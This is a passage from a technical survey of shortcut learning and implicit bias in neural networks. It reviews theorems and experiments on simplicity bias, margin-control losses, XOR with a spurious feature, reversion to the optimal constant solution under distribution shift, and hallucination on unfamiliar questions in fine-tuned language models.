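The theorem covers the rest of training only for a special dataset. The inputs form clusters around (1, 0) and (−1, 0) with label +1, and around (0, 1) and (0, −1) with label −1, with symmetric noise in any further coordinates. No linear classifier can separate the two classes. If the starting weights are small enough, the weights converge in direction to those of a network whose units each point at one of the four cluster centres. The proof assumes that a four-unit network behaves this way, and Tsoy and Konstantinov support this assumption with simulations. With 4,096 units, nearly all of them ended up in the four predicted directions.

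They then trained an 18-layer residual network on ten-class dominoes for 256 epochs. The digit always matched the photograph in training but was random at test time. To find out what the network had learned, they fitted a linear classifier to its last-layer features on the test images. The classifier recovered the digit about 99% of the time but the photograph's class at most about 45%. The same network trained on photographs alone reaches around 90%.

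Longer training made the features less useful for classifying photographs. Between epochs 64 and 256, the linear classifier's accuracy on photographs fell by about 8 percentage points with a light penalty on its weights. Without the penalty, accuracy did not fall, but the weights had to be about 50 times larger. The features still contained information about the photograph, but it was very weak relative to the information about the digit.

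### A theorem built on the wide-network limit

Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, connect simplicity bias to the variation-norm theorem of Chizat and Bach. In their data, the coordinates are independent given the label. The first coordinate separates the classes linearly, since it is at least γ for positive examples and at most −γ for negative ones. Every other coordinate needs a nonlinear rule. For instance, it might be near 0 for negative examples and near 1 or −1 for positive ones. At least one of these other coordinates also determines the label by itself.

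For γ ≥ 1, the max-margin network has only two active units, and up to a positive factor its score is

f(x) = max(0, γx₁ + 1) − max(0, 1 − γx₁).

For γ = 1, this is the function that Chizat and Bach's theorem gives for the two training inputs 1 and −1 on a line. Only x₁ affects the score, however many other coordinates predict the label. The network therefore assigns any unseen input with positive x₁ to class +1, even if every other coordinate indicates class −1.

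It is less certain that training reaches this solution. Morwani and colleagues assume that gradient flow converges and that the technical conditions of Chizat and Bach's ReLU theorem hold, including that the limiting landscape V has no kinks. The no-kinks condition probably fails here, as it does when the inputs fill two intervals on a line, because all the margin points have x₁ = ±γ. The formula for the max-margin classifier does not depend on this condition.

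They also tested for the same dependence on a few directions using real images. They trained a network with 100 hidden units on the 2,048 frozen output features of a pretrained 50-layer residual network, then found the few directions in feature space that its inner weights used most. They then built mixed inputs by combining one image's components along those directions with a second image's remaining components.

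On a two-class version of the Imagenette photographs, a single direction largely determined the network's predictions. They matched the label of the image that supplied this direction 90% of the time, close to the normal accuracy of 93%, and the label of the other image 50% of the time, which is chance. On Waterbirds, where the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, the corresponding figures for three directions were 91% and 63%. Chance agreement there is above 50% because the classes are unbalanced. Separate networks trained without these directions still reached high accuracy, so the first networks had left useful features unused.

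The same held for networks that started in the lazy regime, although their weight matrices kept a high rank and Morwani and colleagues had to search for the directions by optimization. These results show that the small networks depend on few directions, but because Imagenette has no planted shortcut, we can't conclude that those directions are the ones that would fail under a shift.

### A stable feature that determines the label

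Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, study a task with a stable feature and a shortcut. Both features are linear, so simplicity bias does not explain why a model would rely on the shortcut. The stable feature always equals the label, so the shortcut adds no information to it, and a classifier could drive the loss to zero using the stable feature alone.

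Each input has a shortcut feature equal to 10 or −10, a stable feature equal to 1 or −1, and 298 coordinates of standard Gaussian noise. The shortcut agrees with the label in 90% of training examples but 10% of test examples. A linear classifier trained on 1,000 examples classified all of them correctly, with a final loss of about 10⁻⁹. Even after 50,000 epochs, its test accuracy was below 40%. It was right on about 90% of the test examples where the shortcut agreed with the label and about 30% of those where it did not. At these accuracies, if a group had equal numbers from each class and every example had a shortcut value of 10, the classifier would put about 80% of the group in class +1.

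The classifier had fitted the exceptions in the training set by memorizing their noise. Puli and colleagues prove that margin maximization can favour this strategy. Let n be the number of training examples, k the number of exceptions, d the input dimension and B the size of the shortcut, and let C₁ and C₂ be constants. If n is large, k < n/10, d ≥ C₁ k log(3n) and B > C₂√(d/k), then with probability at least 1 − 1/(3n) the shortcut contributes more to the max-margin score than the stable feature does. Accuracy on new exceptions is then below 50%. This can happen even when the model has fewer weights than training examples.

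A rough calculation shows why memorizing can be cheap. Let the shortcut contribute s to the score and the stable feature 1 − s, so that ordinary examples score 1. The exceptions then score 1 − 2s, and the noise must supply the missing 2s. In high dimension, the noise vectors are nearly orthogonal, with squared length about d, so this adds about 4ks²/d to the squared norm. The total is

(1 − s)² + s²/B² + 4ks²/d,

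which is smallest at s = 1/(1 + 1/B² + 4k/d). With 10 exceptions, 1,000 dimensions and B = 10, s is 0.95. The squared norm is 0.05, compared with 1 for the stable feature alone.

The same formula casts doubt on how far the theorem explains the experiment. With about 100 exceptions and 300 dimensions, s is only 0.43, so the stable feature contributes more. The overlaps between noise vectors, which the formula ignores, further increase the norm needed for memorizing. The theorem's condition also fails for these numbers unless C₁ is below about 0.4. The low test accuracy may therefore be partly due to finite training time or the optimizer. Adam's ℓ∞ norm, for example, limits only the largest weight, so small weights on hundreds of noise coordinates barely increase it.

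### Losses that keep margins uniform

A classifier that relies only on the stable feature classifies every training example correctly by the same margin. Puli and colleagues prove a converse for their linear task when there are more examples (n) than dimensions (d). Requiring equal margins gives n linear equations in d unknown weights. Weights that use only the stable feature satisfy these equations, and with probability 1 no other weights do.

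This suggests replacing cross-entropy with a loss that rises again once an example's score is high enough. They call this margin control and test four versions:

- The damped loss multiplies the score by a factor that shrinks as the score grows. It is lowest when every example scores about 1.28T on the correct side, where T is a chosen constant. (The paper gives 0.278T, which is the value after damping.)
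- The stitched loss equals the logistic loss up to a threshold and then reflects the score, so that going above the threshold costs as much as falling equally far below it.
- The log penalty adds λ log(1 + f(x)²) to the logistic loss.
- Spectral decoupling adds λf(x)². Pezeshki and others proposed it as a remedy for gradient starvation.

Like label smoothing, these losses have a minimum at finite scores, so the max-margin theorem doesn't apply to them. In the synthetic task, a linear classifier trained with these losses reached close to 100% test accuracy. A neural network trained with them reached 100%, but did worse than chance when trained with cross-entropy.

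Puli and colleagues then used three standard datasets. In Waterbirds, the shortcut is the land or water background. In CelebA, the label is whether a celebrity has blond hair, and the shortcut is gender. In CivilComments, the label is whether an online comment is toxic, and the shortcut is whether it mentions certain demographic groups. Each combination of label and shortcut value defines a group, and the table gives the percent accuracy on the worst group. The first number in each cell comes from runs tuned with group labels on the validation data, and the second comes from runs tuned without them.

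| Training method | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 72.8 / 57.5 | 70.8 / 69.1 | 60.1 / 60.7 |
| Just Train Twice | 75.2 / 53.3 | 71.7 / 71.7 | 69.9 / 53.4 |
| Correct-n-Contrast | 81.1 / 67.8 | 68.0 / 60.0 | 68.8 / 61.4 |
| Damped loss | 79.4 / 70.8 | 78.6 / 74.8 | 69.6 / 65.6 |
| Stitched loss | 81.1 / 76.7 | 75.9 / 74.5 | 67.8 / 66.0 |
| Log penalty | 82.8 / 74.2 | 78.2 / 77.9 | 68.4 / 66.8 |
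| Spectral decoupling | 81.4 / 70.3 | 80.5 / 78.7 | 69.9 / 67.8 |

Just Train Twice and Correct-n-Contrast first train an ordinary model, use it to predict which examples lack the shortcut, and then train a second model that corrects for the shortcut. With group labels for tuning, margin control did about as well as the better of these two methods on CelebA and CivilComments, and clearly better than both on Waterbirds. Without group labels, which is more realistic because people often don't know what the shortcut is, it beat both methods on all three datasets.

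The gains over cross-entropy are consistent but moderate, at 5 to 10 points with group labels, and the worst group still has an error rate of around 17% to 32%. Each figure is an average of only two runs. For cross-entropy on CelebA, the standard deviation was 9.4 points, which is larger than some of the gains on that dataset.

With ordinary cross-entropy, worst-group accuracy on CelebA also varied by more than 20 points depending on the learning rate and weight decay. The best model came from epoch 13 of a run with a high learning rate, when the loss was still about 0.4. Puli and colleagues suggest that such settings stop the margins from growing and so have an effect similar to margin control. At that loss the network is far from a max-margin limit, so this explanation is hard to distinguish from one based on early stopping.

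Margin control also does not help when the shortcut predicts every training label. The training points (1, 3) and (−1, −3) already have equal margins under the weights (1, 3), so a loss that favors equal margins does not push the weights toward a different direction. With more weights than examples, many classifiers give equal margins, including some that use the shortcut.

### Learning XOR in the presence of a shortcut

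*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyzes a two-layer ReLU network with both layers trained by stochastic gradient descent on logistic loss, using fresh examples at every step. Each input has d coordinates, each 1 or −1. The label is −x₁x₂, which is +1 exactly when the first two coordinates differ. This is the exclusive-or (XOR) function, which no linear classifier can compute. The third coordinate is the shortcut, and it disagrees with the label in a fraction λ of examples.

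When the weights are small, each unit's weight on the shortcut grows in proportion to the correlation between x₃ and the label, which is 1 − 2λ. Neither x₁ nor x₂ has any correlation with the label by itself, so the weights for XOR can grow only in proportion to their own tiny size. The proof divides training into three phases:

1. In a very short first phase, the sign of every unit's weight on x₃ comes to match the sign of its outer weight.
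2. The shortcut weights then grow exponentially. The XOR weights can grow at a similar relative rate, but they receive a much weaker initial push, smaller by a factor of about √d. By the end of this phase, the sign of the score equals x₃ on nearly every input.
3. For most of the remaining time, the shortcut weights grow more slowly, because the examples that follow the shortcut already have high scores. Those high scores also weaken the gradient for XOR, so the XOR weights barely grow.

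If λ shrinks faster than 1/log d, accuracy goes to 100% on inputs where the shortcut agrees with the label and to 0% on inputs where it disagrees. An earlier theorem showed that, without the shortcut, a network of this kind learns XOR from about d examples, up to logarithmic factors. That many examples are no longer enough with the shortcut. The predictions are also one-sided in the sense of the opening example, since the network predicts +1 for nearly all random inputs with x₃ = 1, though half the labels are −1.

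The outcome can change when exceptions are more common. The shortcut weights stop growing once the typical score reaches log((1 − λ)/λ), because the gradient from the exceptions then balances the gradient from the other examples. In simulations with 100 coordinates and 10 units, when λ was large enough, some units with small shortcut weights began to learn XOR around step 500. Other units kept large shortcut weights, but the network eventually classified both kinds of input correctly.

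LaBonte and Muthukumar can analyse this case only for a simplified model with one unit, in which XOR overtakes the shortcut for any fixed λ. If the XOR weight starts at 0.001, the computed time until this happens is about 18 units of training time at λ = 0.1, 84 at λ = 0.01 and 570 at λ = 0.001.

### Early training or the final margin

Explanations based on early training and those based on the max-margin solution often predict the same classifier. For example, on the points (1, 3) and (−1, −3), gradient descent from zero moves along (1, 3) from the first step to the limit. The explanations differ on whether longer training reduces reliance on the shortcut. It does on Nagarajan and colleagues' four points and in the simplified XOR model. Under geometric skew, or when memorizing the exceptions adds little enough to the weight norm, the limiting classifier relies on the shortcut, so further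 training cannot remove that reliance.

The duplication experiment is the clearest evidence for early dynamics, because it changes the path of training without changing the max-margin problem. No experiment isolates the max-margin explanation equally well. Puli and colleagues argue that simplicity bias explains what a network learns first but not why it fails to learn the stable feature later. Gradient starvation partly explains this failure, but they point out that its theory relies on an assumption that their linear task violates, although spectral decoupling also works on that task. The success of margin control does not settle which explanation is right either, because a loss that stops scores from growing changes both the final solution and the gradients during training.

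Tsoy and Konstantinov's domino experiment is some evidence that late training matters, since the features for photographs became fainter long after the network had learned the digits. The XOR theorem covers an earlier stage, which ends while the network still misclassifies the exceptions. Implicit bias affects which perfect fit training leads to, and the network has not reached one by then. Both mechanisms are probably real, and which one matters more depends on how common the exceptions are and how long training runs.

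### What planting a feature leaves out

An experimenter who plants a shortcut chooses how large it is, how often it agrees with the label, and whether another feature would be enough to predict the label. The results depend heavily on these choices. In the opening example, shrinking the shortcut from 3 to 0.3 was enough to reverse the prediction. Features in natural data have no agreed size and rarely occupy separate coordinates.

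Networks can also fail without an obvious shortcut. Nagarajan and colleagues tinted most photographs of cats and dogs blue and a minority green, with no relation between tint and label. When they tinted every test image green, a residual network lost at least 20 percentage points of accuracy. They trace the drop to a less visible correlation between the label and the difference between two colour channels. *Feature Contamination* (2024) describes a separate mechanism, in which two-layer ReLU networks learn features uncorrelated with the label alongside the predictive ones and then fail when the distribution shifts.

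When experimenters plant a shortcut in the training data, they can predict which class the network will assign to a group of unseen inputs, because they know the shortcut value the group shares. With natural inputs, they would first have to find out which features the network uses and what values those features take in the new group.

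## Measurements on trained deep networks

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, measured how the outputs of image and text models change as their high-dimensional inputs become less like the training data. This doesn't require knowing which features a network uses. The outputs often moved towards the optimal constant solution (OCS), the output that minimizes average training loss if the network must give the same output for every input.

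The OCS depends on the loss. For cross-entropy, it is the distribution of labels in the training set. If 90% of the labels are +1, the OCS is a 90% probability for class +1, which corresponds to a score of log 9, or about 2.2. For squared error, the OCS is the average of the training targets. The study also used Gaussian negative log-likelihood, which trains a network to output a mean and a standard deviation for a numerical label. The OCS is then the mean and standard deviation of the training labels.

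### Eight datasets and three losses

The study used eight training sets, two from the BREEDS collection. All the networks were convolutional except DistilBERT, a small transformer for text.

| Training data | Network | Shifted test inputs |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | ResNet-20 | the same classes with artificial corruptions |
| ImageNet photographs, 200 classes | ResNet-50 | artistic renditions and sketches |
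| OfficeHome product images | ResNet-50 | photographs, clip art and other art |
| BREEDS living-17 and non-living-26 | ResNet-18 | new subclasses of the same classes |
| Skin lesion images | ResNet-34 | images of patients from other countries |
| UTKFace portraits | VGG-style | blurred portraits |
| Amazon reviews | DistilBERT | misclassified reviews by other users |

To score each shift, Kang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell the test inputs from the training inputs. The OOD score is the average probability the classifier gives to the right answer on the test inputs. It is 0.5 if the classifier cannot tell the two sets apart and 1 if it separates them perfectly. They also measured how far the network's outputs were from the OCS. They used the squared distance for squared error and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution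 differs from another, for the other losses.

Test sets with higher OOD scores generally had outputs closer to the OCS, for all three losses and for both natural and artificial shifts. The OOD score is imperfect, as the paper acknowledges. A test set made up only of training-like inputs that share one feature would score high even if the network handled them well. Distances between the outputs and the OCS are comparable only between test sets with a similar mix of labels.

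The evidence for transformers is weak. To amplify the shift in the Amazon data, Kang and colleagues kept only the reviews that the model misclassified. Classifiers tend to be less confident on inputs they get wrong, so this selection could bring the outputs closer to the OCS even without a shift.

When K classes are equally common, the KL divergence from the OCS is log K minus the entropy of the prediction. On CIFAR-10 it ranges from 2.3 for a completely confident prediction to zero for a uniform one, so moving towards the OCS is the same as losing confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel had already found lower confidence on unfamiliar inputs, so the cross-entropy results are also less surprising.

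On unusual inputs, the variance predicted by Gaussian models trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 rose towards the variance of the training labels. If such inputs simply made every output smaller, the predicted variance would have fallen, so these models provide a better test of that explanation.

### Near the constant, on one side or both

The distance from the OCS does not show how a network divides a group of inputs between the classes. With two equally common classes, the OCS is a score of zero, which lies on the decision boundary. If a network gives every strange input a score of 0.1, the KL divergence from the OCS is only about 0.001, but the network puts all of them in class +1. If the scores instead vary between −0.1 and 0.1, the distance is similarly small, but the predictions can be split between the classes.

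When labels are imbalanced, reversion to the optimal constant solution (OCS) implies one-sided predictions. With 90% positive labels, the OCS is a score of about 2.2, so an output near it is well inside class +1. When labels are balanced, we would need the share of out-of-distribution inputs assigned to each class to tell whether predictions are one-sided, and the distances to the OCS do not provide it.

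### Features that shrink from layer to layer

Kang and colleagues looked for the cause inside a small MNIST network tested on rotated digits and a CIFAR-10 network tested on noisy images. They measured the size of the signal at each layer after multiplication by the layer's weights, relative to its size for training-like inputs. In the later layers, this relative size fell as the rotation or noise increased.

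They also measured what share of the features lay along the directions that a late layer's weights amplify most. That share fell as the shift grew, which would explain the weaker signal. The losses multiply across layers, so if each of four layers passes on 60% as much signal for an unfamiliar input as for a familiar one, the final signal is 13% as strong. The constants in each layer do not depend on the input, so they make up more of the output as the signal weakens.

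Finally, they replaced the signal entering a late layer with zeros, so that only constants contributed to the output. The output was close to the OCS for networks trained with either cross-entropy or squared error. The shrinking features and the match with the OCS also appeared in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Smaller networks showed similar trends with and without normalization layers, which rescale the features during training.

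Two exceptions support this explanation. The first is adversarial images, which Kang and colleagues made by changing each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss. These images got a higher OOD score than ordinary digits, but the network's outputs on them were further from the OCS. Their features were larger than the originals' at every layer, perhaps because the adversarial changes align with the weights.

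The second exception is a model that estimates age from portraits. Blurring the portraits made the features smaller and moved the predictions towards the OCS. But impulse noise, which leaves scattered bad pixels, made the features larger and raised the predicted ages, moving them away from the OCS. Kang and colleagues suggest that the model used uneven skin texture as a sign of wrinkles. These errors were also one-sided, but a learned feature seems to have determined their direction.

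### Does the theory predict shrinking features?

The features of familiar inputs cannot be small. If the layers after layer j can stretch a vector by at most a factor of C₀ in total, a score of γ requires features of length at least γ/C₀ at layer j. Proposition 4.1 gives a corresponding result for the average feature length on new inputs from the training distribution.

Theorem 4.1 concerns how a deep ReLU network without bias terms, trained by gradient flow, behaves on inputs outside the training distribution. Under the conditions in the appendix, this network must be deeper and wider than another network that separates the data and has at least two layers. The theorem therefore applies only to networks with at least three layers and doesn't cover the two-layer networks of Chizat and Bach or of Yun and colleagues.

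The proof also assumes that training reaches the global optimum of the margin problem. Gradient flow is guaranteed to reach only a KKT point, which can be much worse than the global optimum, as Vardi and colleagues' two-unit example shows.

Even with this assumption, the theorem does not establish that the output becomes small. Up to constant factors, its bound on the average size of the output for strange inputs is

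C₀(ε + C₂^(−1/L) √((L + 1)/L)),

where L is the number of layers and ε limits the part of the features along one special direction. As L grows, the second term in the brackets approaches 1. Since C₀ is at least 1 and the smallest training score is also 1, the bound allows strange inputs to score as high as training examples, even when ε is zero.

The proof contains a tighter intermediate expression that would vanish with depth if the weight matrices approached rank one. But the derivation shows only that a matrix's largest singular value is, on average over the layers, at least about 1/√2 of its Frobenius norm. The next step absorbs this factor into a constant raised to the power 1/L, so it disappears for large L. If the factor is kept, a second direction can be as strong as the first, so features with no component along the special direction can still produce a large output.

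The measurements of shrinking features don't depend on this theorem. For two-layer networks, the earlier calculation from the KKT conditions gives an exact version, but only for inputs orthogonal to every training input.

### Does the intercept follow the labels?

Proposition 4.2 covers a deep ReLU network that has an intercept b added to its final score and is trained with exponential loss. In this setting, b is proportional to the sum of the labels of the margin points. If those points have the same mix of labels as the training set, b should resemble the OCS.

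The sum in the proposition is unweighted. The proof in the appendix assumes every margin point has the same loss, but it selects these points by y f(x), which leaves out the intercept b. Suppose y f(x) is 1 at all of them and b is 0.5. With the intercept included, the positive examples have a margin of 1.5 and the negative ones 0.5, so under exponential loss each negative example has e times the weight of each positive one in the gradient.

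Including the intercept when selecting margin points does not make the weights equal either. For a linear classifier, the intercept is b = Σ α_n y_n, where the coefficients α_n come from the KKT conditions. In the earlier example with 50 orthogonal examples per class and negative inputs twice as long, every example is a margin point, so the unweighted sum of the labels is zero. The coefficients are 0.409 for positive examples and 0.398 for negative ones, and 50 times their difference gives an intercept of 0.59.

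The proof also determines only the sign of the intercept's growth, while the OCS is a specific finite number. For exponential loss with 90% positive labels, it is ½ log 9, or about 1.1. The intercept of a linear classifier trained on the 90-against-10 example eventually exceeds this value, because it keeps growing with the training scores.

A two-layer ReLU network with an output intercept is not homogeneous, because the intercept grows more slowly than the rest of the score when all the parameters are scaled up. Cai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks*, prove a KKT theorem that covers such networks, as well as many networks with residual connections, which Vardi's survey had described as poorly understood. The theorem assumes exponential loss and requires training to reach a small enough loss. For the two-layer network above,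 a summed loss below exp(−‖θ‖) is enough.

The limiting margin problem keeps only the part of the score that grows fastest with the parameters, so it omits the output intercept. As in homogeneous two-layer networks, the training scores grow like log t and the loss falls like 1/(t log t). The intercept's rate of change is at most the average exponential loss, so the intercept grows at most like log log t. Squaring the training time doubles log t but adds only 0.7 to log log t. The constants inside the hidden units keep their share of the score because they are multiplied by outer weights that also grow.

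Kunin, Yamamura and colleagues (2022), in *The Asymmetric Maximum Margin Bias of Quasi-Homogeneous Neural Networks*, study networks that need the intercept. A ReLU network without any constants gives the one-dimensional inputs 1 and 2 scores of the same sign, so it needs an output intercept to separate them. This intercept must grow in proportion to the scores. Under their assumptions, including convergence of the suitably rescaled parameters, training reaches a KKT point of a problem that minimizes only the parameters that must grow fastest, here the intercept. They conjecture that training discards such parameters when the network does not need them, which agrees with the result of Cai and colleagues.

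### A match that may date from early training

Max-margin theory is an unlikely general explanation for reversion to the OCS. Reversion also occurs with squared error and Gaussian likelihood, which have no exponential tail. Several of the cross-entropy runs used weight decay, which stops the weights from growing without limit.

Early training offers another explanation. *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues, 2024) found that networks approach the optimal constant solution (OCS) before they learn to distinguish their inputs. The paper proves this for linear networks with constant (bias) terms, trained on squared error, when the data have a certain symmetry. The part of the solution shared by all inputs then has the largest singular value, so the network learns it first. People learning the same task over three days showed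 a similar early bias.

Convolutional networks without constants also approached the OCS early when trained on MNIST digits. The images resemble one another enough for their common part to act as an intercept. When Rubruck and colleagues placed each class of digits in its own region of a larger image, so that the classes no longer overlapped, the early approach to the OCS disappeared.

This agrees with the calculation for copied examples, in which the intercept depends first on the label frequencies and only later on the margin points. A network that stops training well before the limit could therefore keep constants close to the OCS. This could plausibly explain the match in trained networks, but testing it directly would require tracking both the constants and the predictions on inputs outside the training distribution during the same training run.

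### Abstaining on strange inputs

If a network reverts to a known constant, its designer can choose a loss that makes this constant a safe answer. Kang and colleagues tested this with a task in which a model can name a class or abstain. The reward is +1 for a correct class, −4 for a wrong class and 0 for abstaining.

One model, trained with squared error, predicted the reward for each option and chose the option with the highest prediction. A correct class earns 1 and a wrong class earns −4, so with ten equally common classes, always choosing the same class earns an average of 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5. The OCS is therefore −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining, so a model whose predictions revert to the OCS abstains.

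The comparison model was an ordinary cross-entropy classifier. Abstaining was never the correct label in its training data, so its OCS gives abstaining zero probability. On CIFAR-10, OfficeHome and the two BREEDS datasets, the reward model abstained more often as the shift increased, while the classifier almost never abstained. Both earned similar rewards on the training distribution, but the reward model's advantage over the classifier grew with the shift.

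A third policy, used as an upper limit on performance, adjusted a classifier's confidence using the shifted test data, then abstained whenever the expected reward for naming a class was negative. That reward is 5p − 4, where p is the probability of being right, so the policy abstained below 80% confidence. The experiment did not include a classifier that applies the same threshold without access to the shifted data. Such a classifier would also abstain as its confidence falls, so the gap between the two main models is partly due to how they turn outputs into decisions.

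Reversion would not produce caution if 90% of the training labels belonged to one class. Always naming that class would earn 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.5 on average, so a reward model that reverts to the OCS would assign every unfamiliar input to the majority class instead of abstaining.

### When confidence rises instead

These results need not conflict with Hein and colleagues' theorem that ReLU networks become arbitrarily confident far from the training data. The theorem is about inputs that grow along a fixed direction, whereas most of the shifts above change an image's content and keep its pixel values in their usual range.

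A single classifier can score some unseen inputs close to the constant and make confident predictions on others. In the 90-against-10 linear example, training examples score 1 or −1. If each unit of length in an unseen direction changes the score by −0.05, an input of length r in that direction scores 0.79 − 0.05r. At length 1, the score is 0.74, close to the constant. At length 100, it is −4.2, a prediction of the opposite class that is more confident than the prediction for any training example.

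The effect of a random change also depends on the number of dimensions. In 1,000 dimensions, a random direction typically has an overlap of about 0.03 with any given direction, so a random change lies mostly outside the few directions that a network uses. In two dimensions, the typical overlap is about 0.7. Kang and colleagues limit their hypothesis to high-dimensional inputs.

In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained ensembles of networks on a radial chirp, a wave whose frequency changes with distance from the centre. The ensembles were confidently wrong on distant inputs. They also measured a network with GELU units, which are similar to ReLUs but smooth. Each GELU unit flattens out on one side, but the network's output diverged on both sides, so growth far from the data is not limited to piecewise linear networks.

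To predict the effect of a shift, we need to know how strongly the new inputs activate the learned features, not just how large the shift is. Adversarial images, for example, stay close to the originals but produce larger features because their changes are chosen to affect the output. The OOD score doesn't measure how strongly inputs activate the learned features.

### Unfamiliar questions and language models

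In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024), Kang, Wallace and colleagues looked for a similar default in the pretrained 7-billion-parameter language model Llama 2. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, specialized dataset. The researchers hypothesize that during fine-tuning, the model learns a "blind guess" for questions it lacks the knowledge to answer, and later gives the same guess for other unfamiliar questions. The blind guess is the constant response that minimizes the loss on only the unfamiliar fine-tuning examples, while the OCS minimizes it on the whole training set.

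One experiment tested whether a fine-tuned model's predictions on unfamiliar questions follow the labels of the unfamiliar fine-tuning examples or those of the whole fine-tuning set. It used multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark, and counted a question as unfamiliar if the pretrained model gave the correct answer a low probability. In one fine-tuning set, the labels of familiar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, while those of unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. As new questions became less familiar, the model's predictions approached an even split between B and C, whatever the right answer. If the predictions had followed the label frequencies of the whole set, they would also have given some probability to A and D.

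An experiment with trivia questions varied which fine-tuning questions were labeled "I don't know" while keeping the number of these labels fixed. When only unfamiliar questions had the label, the model answered "I don't know" more often as new questions became less familiar. When the labels were assigned regardless of familiarity, how often the model gave that answer did not depend on how familiar the new questions were.

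Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards for its own answers, gave a similar result. With rewards of +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one, guessing among four options earns −1.75 on average. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions when abstaining earned −3 and abstained on them when abstaining earned 0.

The clearest one-sided predictions came from reward models that rated answers for correctness. Half of the familiar fine-tuning examples were correct. The unfamiliar examples were a small, identifiable part of the training data. When they were all correct, the model's ratings of unfamiliar answers moved towards "correct", even for wrong answers. When they were all incorrect, the ratings moved towards "incorrect".

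Kang and colleagues used this to make reward models more cautious about long answers. They trained the cautious model on answers from Llama 2 itself, which makes more mistakes on subjects it doesn't know, so the unfamiliar examples mostly had low rewards. They trained a standard reward model on answers from GPT-3.5. The share of true facts in generated biographies was 47% after ordinary fine-tuning, 53% after reinforcement learning with the standard reward model and 64% with the cautious one. For summaries of book and film plots, the shares were 45%, 54% and 80%. The cautious model's training answers were also more like those it later judged, so its low default rating may not account for the whole improvement.
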